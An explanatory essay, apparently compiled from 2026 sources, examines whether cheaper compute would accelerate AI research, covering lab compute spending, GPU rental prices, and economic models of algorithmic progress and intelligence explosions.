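# Would cheaper training compute accelerate AI research?

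## What AI researchers use compute for, and how it can get cheaper

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network predicts text or solves problems well. Training a model and using it both consist of arithmetic. AI researchers use "compute" to mean both this arithmetic, measured in operations, and the chips that perform it, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and similar accelerators. *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (Axios, 2026) also includes networking and storage in compute capacity.

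AI research needs compute because it is mostly experimental. Theory rarely settles whether a change to a training method will help, so researchers train a model with the change to find out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, an essay on why research has sped up at the maker of the Claude models, Tadepalli (2026) treats labor and compute as inputs that limit each other. Researchers need enough compute to test their ideas, and compute is useful only when researchers have experiments to run on it. Whether cheaper compute would speed up research depends on how labs use compute now and on which sense of "cheaper" one means.

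### From a small test to a finished model

Suppose a laboratory has not yet adopted the mixture of experts, a network design in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. (In a conventional "dense" network, every part processes every piece.) Its researchers begin by giving two small models, one of each design, the same training. Then they compare the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Researchers can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training.

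A test of this size costs very little. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, convert operations into money like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip they take a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2.50, the formula gives these costs:

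| Size of training run (operations) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 112 | $280 |
| 10²² | 11,200 | $28,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.1 million | $2.8 million |
| 10²⁶ | 112 million | $280 million |

Research needs substantial compute because small tests like the $280 one are not always a good guide. Some ideas look weak in small runs and strong in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for the mixture of experts. The design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense network in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that judged the idea on the small run alone might well shelve it. Some changes even do harm in small runs and help only in larger ones.

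So the researchers repeat the comparison at 10²¹, then 10²², perhaps up to 10²⁴, using ten times as much compute at each step. They abandon most ideas along the way. People disagree about how large a test must be before its result can be trusted, and much of the argument over whether compute limits research depends on this. Experiment compute is the compute used in all these trials, including the failed ones.

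An idea that survives goes into a final training run, which produces a model for release. The run begins with pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to good attempts. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning teaches the model to behave as a helpful and honest assistant and to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

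Running a trained model takes inference compute. Companies use it to serve customers, but research also uses a good deal of it. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from, and laboratories also run models to write synthetic training data. AI systems that work as researchers use inference compute whenever they think, plan or write code, and they also use experiment compute whenever they test something.

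Inventions like this raise the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. On Davidson's invented numbers, a laboratory that once needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some level could reach it with the mixture of experts using about a quarter of that, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Growth in algorithmic efficiency over time is called algorithmic progress. The same invention would have been a 10% gain if measured at 10²⁰ operations, so a figure for algorithmic progress means little without the scale at which it holds.

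### Three meanings of "cheaper compute"

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on trials of 10²² operations each. At $28,000 apiece it can afford about 350 of them. There are three ways it might get to 700:

- The price per operation halves, because rents fall or because new chips do more for the money.
- Researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the operations.
- The laboratory gets twice as many chips, by doubling its budget or by taking chips away from its own customers.

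From inside the laboratory these look much the same. For the industry as a whole they are very different.

If the supply of chips is fixed, a lower price does not increase the number of experiments the industry can run. The number of operations the world can perform in a year is the number of chips, times their speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve, times the hours in a year. Price is not one of these factors. Suppose there are 1,000 chips, all busy with research, and ten laboratories rent 100 each. If the rent halves, each laboratory can afford 200 chips, but there are still only 1,000, so either the laboratories bid the rent back up or some cannot rent all the chips they want. The lower rent moves money from chip owners to renters. A single laboratory that gets a private discount can run more experiments, but it does so with chips that another laboratory would otherwise have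 used.

The argument assumes that the chips are busy, and some are not. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a sample disclosure of how a laboratory might report its compute use, in which 7% of capacity is idle. That figure is illustrative, not a measurement, but a lower price can bring any idle chips into use.

It also depends on the amount of research compute being fixed, but laboratories can take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, recommender systems, smaller developers and other uses. Laboratories would normally get those chips by outbidding the other users, so the number of experiments would grow while the price of compute rose.

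When compute gets cheaper because manufacturers have learned to make better chips, the same spending produces more operations. Supply is not fixed in this case, so researchers run more experiments. The increase comes from the extra operations, which the lower price makes available to labs.

An algorithmic improvement that reduces the operations needed per result helps everyone who knows the method, without anyone having to acquire more chips. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

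A laboratory can also simply get more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, about 400,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute grew roughly fourfold each year, faster than the world's stock, which tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

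After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. That looks feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI does not predict that research would halt, since companies can keep training new models with the chips they have.

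### How laboratories divide their compute

Denain and Wu provide the best public evidence on the split between experiments and final runs. For OpenAI, they use an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they take research and development (R&D) compute spending from the documents both companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They use the formula above to estimate what the final runs of the companies' released models cost, and match each period of spending to models released a quarter later.

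| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share going to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

So between three quarters and nine tenths of the money went to something other than training the models that the companies released. That spending includes trials at various scales, but also synthetic data and models that were trained and never released, so not all of it was experiment compute. Nobody outside the companies can separate these uses.

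The individual percentages are uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu can only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding all Hailuo models from the training total lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because the denominator still includes Hailuo's research spending.

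They also warn that these are shares of spending, and that a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. Experimental jobs crash, wait for one another and leave chips idle during debugging, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. If final runs got twice as many operations per dollar as other work, a final run with 10% of the spending would use 18% of the operations, and most operations would still go to other work.

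Companies behind the frontier might spend less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's spending fits this hypothesis but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu are right not to conclude much from three companies.

Customers take a further slice. A breakdown of company spending by Epoch AI sets R&D compute beside the inference compute that serves users:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Q1–Q3 2025 | Z.ai, H1 2025 |
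|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute for users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and all other costs | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research took about 60% of the compute spending at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Anthropic had by far the most revenue of the three, and a company with many paying users plausibly spends a larger share of its compute budget on serving them. Anthropic's figures are also the least certain, because they rest on press reports of projections made late in the year, and Epoch estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%.

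Anthropic's IPO filing gives firmer numbers for 2026. The company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, even though revenue was growing extremely fast, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By then compute costs had risen to 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

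Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that laboratories regularly report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. Reporting compute is appealing partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a small sample, but if that week was typical, most of Anthropic's research compute was not yet going to AI-driven research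 in summer 2026, and that share could have grown a lot without any new chips.

### How large Claude's training runs are

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures in response to a similar disclosure two weeks earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An accompanying statement about compute surprised many people: most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high.

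backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passes on a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of this kind, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models and revised the guess down after the news. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's loss chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company has not released, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

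A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $280 million on the assumptions in the table of run sizes, or only about 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, and reinforcement learning uses much less of each chip's capacity. At 5% utilization, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, the same run would cost $1.4 billion, or about 16% of the bill. Anthropic also released several models in the year, but most used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some far fewer, and the final runs of released models probably account for much less than the whole R&D budget.

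Kaplan's article calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though it also says that the training runs are smaller than people think and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. These claims are consistent if most research compute goes into finding better algorithms rather than into final training runs, which is roughly the pattern that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI two years earlier. But Kaplan is describing how one company sees its own needs, and a company can value compute highly without anyone having measured how much more of it would speed up the company's research.

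### Whether compute got cheaper in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar spent on new chips has bought about 30% more operations than the year before, which means the cost per operation has fallen by about 23% a year.

The hourly price of renting a GPU, however, rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. The most likely cause, according to the same Epoch AI analysis, was demand for capacity from OpenAI and Anthropic. An H100 does the same amount of work per hour in May as in January, so the price per operation for someone renting one rose by the same amount. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, a cloud company, later raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, starting October 1.

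The price of an hour of computing at a given time is hard to determine. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). A researcher who compared an advertised price from one month with a transaction price from another could mistake the difference between the two measures for a change in price.

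In late November the direction of rental prices became less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported mixed prices for Nvidia chips in the week to November 28. The implied rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, and the older H100 and H200 also rose, while the newer, more expensive B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. An overview of AI chips in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated on November 18, still described demand as exceeding supply. A few weeks of mixed prices could be the start of a glut or could mean little.

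For most of 2026, compute was getting scarcer in the sense that demand outran supply and renters paid more, even though the total amount of compute was growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips are better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. If that holds up, running the model behind an automated researcher has been getting cheaper faster than running its experiments. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) described the larger pattern as a Jevons paradox, in which people often use so much more of a thing when it becomes more efficient that total spending on it rises. Chips and software improved, but usage grew faster, and the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand even with capital spending by the largest cloud companies heading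 for nearly $700 billion in the year.

The leading laboratories got more compute by spending more on it. Money seems not to have been the obstacle. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. On You's figures, compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. By comparison, a 30% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar is small, and in 2026 a rise of about the same size in chip rental prices could cancel it.

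## How cheaper experiments would speed up algorithmic progress

A laboratory that can afford twice as many experiments will not find better algorithms twice as fast, because somebody still has to think of what to test and researchers have already made many of the easiest discoveries. Economists who study AI research describe this relationship with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

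### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the equation for a single laboratory. With the symbols changed a little to match other papers, it is:

improvement in A per year = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, which the laboratory produces from research labor L and experiment compute E. θ is a constant that sets the units.

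Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a sense of how A moves. The compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure A grew about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives this proportional growth, the pace of algorithmic progress, directly:

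pace = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as research advances. Researchers can discover each improvement only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. For the same research effort, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency slows the pace of progress by 16% if β is 0.25 and by half if β is 1.

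Research effort needs a formula of its own. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^α × E^(1−α)

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort. Doubling only one increases it by less, but more of either always helps. In this model, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, equals 1. If the true value is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that extra labor can't raise while compute stays fixed. Whether σ is below 1 is one of the main disputes in this field.

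The exponent λ accounts for the penalty for working in parallel. Two teams working at the same time may have the same idea, or one may run an experiment that the other's result would have made unnecessary. If there is no penalty, λ is 1 and doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort raises the pace by only 52%.

Davidson and Houlden compare adding researchers with speeding them up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under their median guesses (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), 30 times as many researchers would raise the pace of algorithmic progress 2.8-fold. The same researchers thinking 30 times as fast would raise it 5.5-fold, because a fast researcher can see one result before choosing the next test.

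It is less clear whether the penalty, λ, should also apply to experiments. In Forethought's main equation, λ applies to all research effort, and doubling experiment compute raises the pace of progress by 23%. In its rough calculation of automation's initial effect, λ applies only to the number of researchers, and doubling compute would raise the pace by 41%. The two figures differ only because the exponent is applied to different terms, so precise figures in this literature are best read as rough estimates.

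### What a doubling of compute is worth

Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organization Redwood Research proposes a simple version for quick estimates, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means how fast the laboratory's people work, so a value of 2 means that everyone works twice as fast. Greenblatt wrote the formula to estimate how much AI progress would speed up if employees worked faster, but it works equally well for chips. Doubling experiment compute while labor stays the same multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Ten times the compute multiplies it by about 2.8. If a laboratory's algorithms had been improving threefold a year, at 1.37 times the pace they would improve about 4.5-fold a year for as long as the faster pace lasted.

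Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on compute | Pace with 2 times the compute | Pace with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23× | 2.0× | 10 times |
| 0.45 | 1.37× | 2.8× | 4.7 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62× | 5.0× | 2.7 times |

Even with the highest exponent, halving the price does not double the pace. Greenblatt intends the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, since a function that looks like Cobb-Douglas over a modest range could behave quite differently over several orders of magnitude.

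Laboratories' budgets offer a rough check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm buys the mix of inputs that yields the most research per dollar, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. A firm that got more from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would keep moving money into chips until the two matched. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's expenses for 2025, R&D compute makes up 59% of the total, excluding the cost of serving users. Compute's share of research spending could be higher than that, because research staff account for only part of the remaining 41%, or lower, because some of the R&D compute goes to final training runs and inference. An exponent of around a half would fit, which is a little above Greenblatt's central figure and well within the range. However, companies set their budgets by what they expect the next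 dollar to buy, and those expectations may be wrong.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. On that split, doubling experiment compute alone would speed up overall AI progress by about 24%, and increasing it tenfold would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast.

### One price cut and a steady fall in price

These figures describe the pace just after compute becomes more plentiful. They leave out diminishing returns, which Redwood Research sets aside explicitly.

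Suppose chipmakers double the number of operations that a dollar buys, once, and laboratories go on spending what they had planned to spend. Experiment compute is then twice what it would have been, and stays so. Suppose also that research effort was tripling every year and algorithmic efficiency was tripling with it, which are roughly the values that Cunningham and colleagues use. Greenblatt's exponents for labor and compute, with β and λ both set to 1, then give this path:

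| Time after the price cut | Pace, compared with no cut | Level of algorithms, compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.37× | 1.00× |
| 6 months | 1.18× | 1.15× |
| 1 year | 1.10× | 1.24× |
| 2 years | 1.03× | 1.33× |
| Long run | 1.00× | 1.37× |

The price cut permanently raises the level of algorithms, A, but speeds up its growth only temporarily. Tadepalli derives a form of the equation that shows why, in which A depends on all the research ever done. After the price cut, each month's new research is 37% larger than it would have been, while the research from before the cut is unchanged. As the old research shrinks to a tiny part of the total, the total approaches 37% above where it would have been. From then on it grows at the old rate.

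Other exponents change the numbers but not the overall pattern. With Forethought's median values, progress is only 23% faster at first, but software ends up about 2.3 times as good as it would otherwise have been, because a β of 0.25 means that new ideas become harder to find only slowly. Software gets about halfway to that gain in roughly a year if it would otherwise have doubled every three months. Forethought assumes that doubling time for its broad measure of software progress, which counts gains in capability as well as efficiency.

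The size of the lasting gain depends on the ratio λ ÷ β, usually written r and called the returns to research. It is the number of times algorithms double in quality when total research effort doubles. Tadepalli collects published estimates, whose central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. If compute's exponent is 0.45, doubling experiment compute once would eventually make algorithms between 30% and 80% better than they would otherwise be. This range is rough, partly because many of the estimates measure research effort by counting researchers, not chips.

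The pace falls back in the table because labor grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the algorithms. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms supply more research labor from the same chips, so a one-time gain in algorithms keeps producing further gains. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips, which is called software-only acceleration. On Forethought's median values, the feedback is only just strong enough, and each doubling of software raises the pace by about 3.5%.

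Opinions differ on whether real returns exceed that threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent such an acceleration, but acknowledges that the data are limited and the models stylized. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That model also ignores the possibility that experiment compute becomes a bottleneck. A price cut that arrived while AI was doing most of the research could therefore have a longer-lasting effect than the table suggests, but how much longer is very uncertain.

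A steady fall in price works differently from a single cut. Chips have been giving about 30% more operations per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, and laboratories' current pace already includes the benefit. Another year of the same improvement would help to keep the pace where it is. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the long-run relationship:

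growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × [α × growth of L + (1−α) × growth of E]

Growth here is measured in logarithms, so a tripling counts as ln 3. The pace of algorithmic progress settles at a level that depends on how fast the laboratory's labor and compute are growing, not on how much of either it has. A permanent increase in compute's growth rate permanently raises that pace.

In the example above, the 30% annual improvement in chips accounts for about a ninth of the pace of algorithmic progress. If chips stopped improving and everything else grew as before, algorithms would improve about 2.7-fold a year instead of threefold. If chips improved twice as fast, so that a dollar bought 69% more operations each year, algorithms would improve about 3.4-fold. A realistic change in how fast compute gets cheaper would thus affect research fairly little at a laboratory such as Anthropic, whose fourfold annual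 growth in compute spending adds more than five times as much to the growth of E as the improvement in chips does.

Whitfill and colleagues give compute a larger role than this. In their main model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth in AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow after about 2028, and in the model this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

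The dates are outdated because the researchers extrapolated a doubling of the horizon every seven months, and the evaluator METR has since measured one every 131 days from 2023 onward. The proportionality also rests on an assumption that rules out software-only acceleration. In an appendix, the researchers allow that algorithms may also depend on labor, in which case a compute slowdown does less damage as long as research labor keeps growing at its old rate. Their supporting test checks a different part of the model, namely whether time horizon rises steadily with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They tested two families of AI models and do not consider the result decisive.

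Because compute is growing so quickly, the pace of algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months, not decades. A burst of cheaper compute would therefore affect research soon, and most of its effect on the pace would also end fairly soon.

### Where the savings go

The analysis so far rests on the strong assumption that a laboratory spends every saving on experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe a laboratory as choosing at once how much compute to use for training models, running them and doing research, and how many people to hire. When the price of compute falls, the laboratory's whole budget buys more, and the laboratory decides how to divide the gain among these uses.

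Suppose a laboratory uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for experiments, 10 for final training runs and 30 for customers. (This split is invented, but it is not far from what Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures suggest.) If the price of compute halves, the same budget buys 200 units. By Greenblatt's formula, keeping the same split would double experiment compute and speed up algorithmic progress by 37%. The gain would be 56% if all 100 extra units went to experiments, 20% if only 30 did, and zero if they all went to customers.

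When demand is as high as it was for most of 2026, customers compete strongly with research for compute, because a laboratory that is turning away paying customers has a strong reason to serve them first. This may only delay the benefit to research, since the revenue can pay for more chips later, provided enough chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their fuller model, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, and that revenue buys more compute for every purpose, including experiments.

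Larger final runs take chips away from experiments, and they can also make each useful experiment bigger. If researchers need to test ideas at, say, a tenth of the size of the final run, then a laboratory that doubles both its experiment compute and its final run can run only as many of these tests as before. According to Forethought, rising compute has not increased the number of experiments that laboratories can run near the size of their best models. Laboratories can run far more experiments than before at the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but this helps only to the extent that small tests are reliable.

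Spending the savings on a larger final run still makes AI better, but it does so by adding training compute, which Greenblatt credits with a third of progress, rather than by speeding up research.

### More experiments or shorter ones

When a laboratory spends its savings on research, it can run more experiments more easily than it can finish each one sooner. Training steps must run in order because each starts from the network the previous step produced. Engineers can split a step among more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results, and beyond some point adding chips barely shortens the run.

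Suppose a research project needs four two-week experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. The project takes eight weeks. With twice as many chips, the researchers can try two designs at every stage and may get a better result or avoid a dead end, but they will probably still need most of the eight weeks.

The effect on research speed depends on how experiments become cheaper. If chip rents fall or a laboratory acquires more chips of the same kind, the immediate benefit is that it can run more experiments at once. A chip that is twice as fast can finish the same experiment in about half the time. A method that needs half as many operations can do the same on existing chips, if the saving comes from fewer training steps or less work per step. Research that proceeds by trial and error benefits more from the faster chip or such a method than from running twice as many experiments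 at once.

Greenblatt acknowledges that extra parallel compute is less useful than faster compute, but doubts that this makes a huge difference in practice. That seems reasonable for a doubling of compute, since laboratories generally have a long queue of ideas to test and most of the tests do not depend on one another. It is harder to believe for increases of ten or thirty times, because good, independent ideas could run short. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automated research leads to explosive growth if researchers can split up the work without limit. A soft limit slows the explosion, and a hard limit prevents it. The article also suggests ways around the limit besides adding workers, such as AI systems that develop better judgment about which research to pursue.

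### The length of a training run

A better algorithm raises algorithmic efficiency as soon as researchers know that it works, but they don't have a model that uses it until a training run ends. Human researchers can keep working in the meantime. When AI systems do the research, however, an improvement in training makes the researchers better only after someone has trained a new model.

Davidson, who together with Daniel Eth has argued that automated research could lead to accelerating progress, examines the delay caused by training each new model in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and each company released new frontier models one to two years apart. If training time stayed fixed, it would eventually limit how often new generations could appear, however fast research became.

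Davidson's main answer is that laboratories can use some of their algorithmic gains to shorten training runs. They normally use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable model with half the operations, and so in half the time. Davidson guessed that AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Halving the length of training runs as well would take a sixth doubling, so the acceleration would still happen but take about 20% longer.

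Retraining would most slow the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest, because it adds one doubling to the software progress needed for the pace to double. If software otherwise needed to double only once, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The later median values from Davidson and Houlden imply about 20 doublings, so one more would hardly matter.

This answer requires that laboratories have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. Davidson also modelled what happens if they have not, and full automation arrives suddenly while training is still slow. In these models algorithms double in efficiency roughly every month at the start. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite, a mathematical endpoint that real systems would never reach but that allows a comparison:

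| Doublings of software that double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run lasts 100 days and doubles it if the run lasts 30 days, so the delay is much larger than 20% if automation comes as a surprise.

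Forethought also describes ways to improve AI systems without a new training run. Better prompts and tools take effect immediately, as do methods that let a trained model run on less compute, such as storing its numbers with less precision. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model, may work nearly as quickly. Laboratories can also keep training an existing model, using better algorithms as they arrive, and continue their research while the next model trains. Davidson left most of these out of the calculations, so the delays in the table may be too long.

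However, the main workaround depends on spreading a training run over enough chips. Davidson notes that if laboratories cannot do this, retraining could slow progress much more. The same limit applies to cheap compute in general. A laboratory that can afford ten times as many chips can run many more experiments at once, but if its most informative experiments take weeks because their steps must happen in order, it will still wait weeks for the results.

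## Why limited compute could cap automated research

An automated researcher is a program, so a laboratory can run more copies of it, or run it faster, without hiring anyone. Getting more chips takes longer. In the Cobb-Douglas function, extra labor can speed up research without limit, even on a fixed stock of chips. With equal exponents on labor and chips, a millionfold increase in labor alone makes research a thousand times as fast. Skeptics doubt this because the researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Economists express that doubt with a formula in which extra labor eventually stops helping.

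### A formula with a ceiling

Cobb-Douglas is a special case of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R, L and E are research effort, labor and experiment compute, as before. The weights α and 1−α set how much each input matters today, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Labor and compute are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when it is negative.

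Measure both inputs in units of today's amounts, so that L, E and R all equal 1. Now hold E at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is −0.4, then L^ρ is 1 ÷ L^0.4, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. In the limit the labor term vanishes and only the compute term remains:

ceiling = (1−α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, at ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, at ρ = −0.2. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson uses R for the pace of algorithmic progress. Under that interpretation, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress at most about 5.7 or 32 times as fast as today, depending on ρ.

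The formula also gives the pace on the way up, with compute fixed and equal weights:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | 316× | No limit |

Small changes in ρ greatly affect the last column but barely affect the first. The ceilings also depend on the weights. In a forum discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work, Whitfill cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If those shares reflect how much each input contributes, compute's weight is 0.59, and the two ceilings drop from 32 to 14 and from 5.7 to 3.8. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, they are instead 54 and 7.4. If the parallel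 penalty λ is 0.6 and applies to all research effort, as in Forethought's main equation, the ceilings with equal weights are 8 and 2.8. Any single figure for the maximum speed of research is therefore very rough.

### When better algorithms stop speeding up research

Whether software-only acceleration happens depends on more than whether research effort has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions. They suppose that someone invents an automated researcher as good as a human, and hold the compute for experiments and for inference fixed. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, then doubles the number of automated researchers.

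The third column shows what each further doubling of A eventually does to the pace under Forethought's median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25):

| Elasticity | Condition for software-only acceleration | Effect of each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | 27% faster |
| σ = 1 | α × λ > β | 3.5% faster |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | 16% slower |

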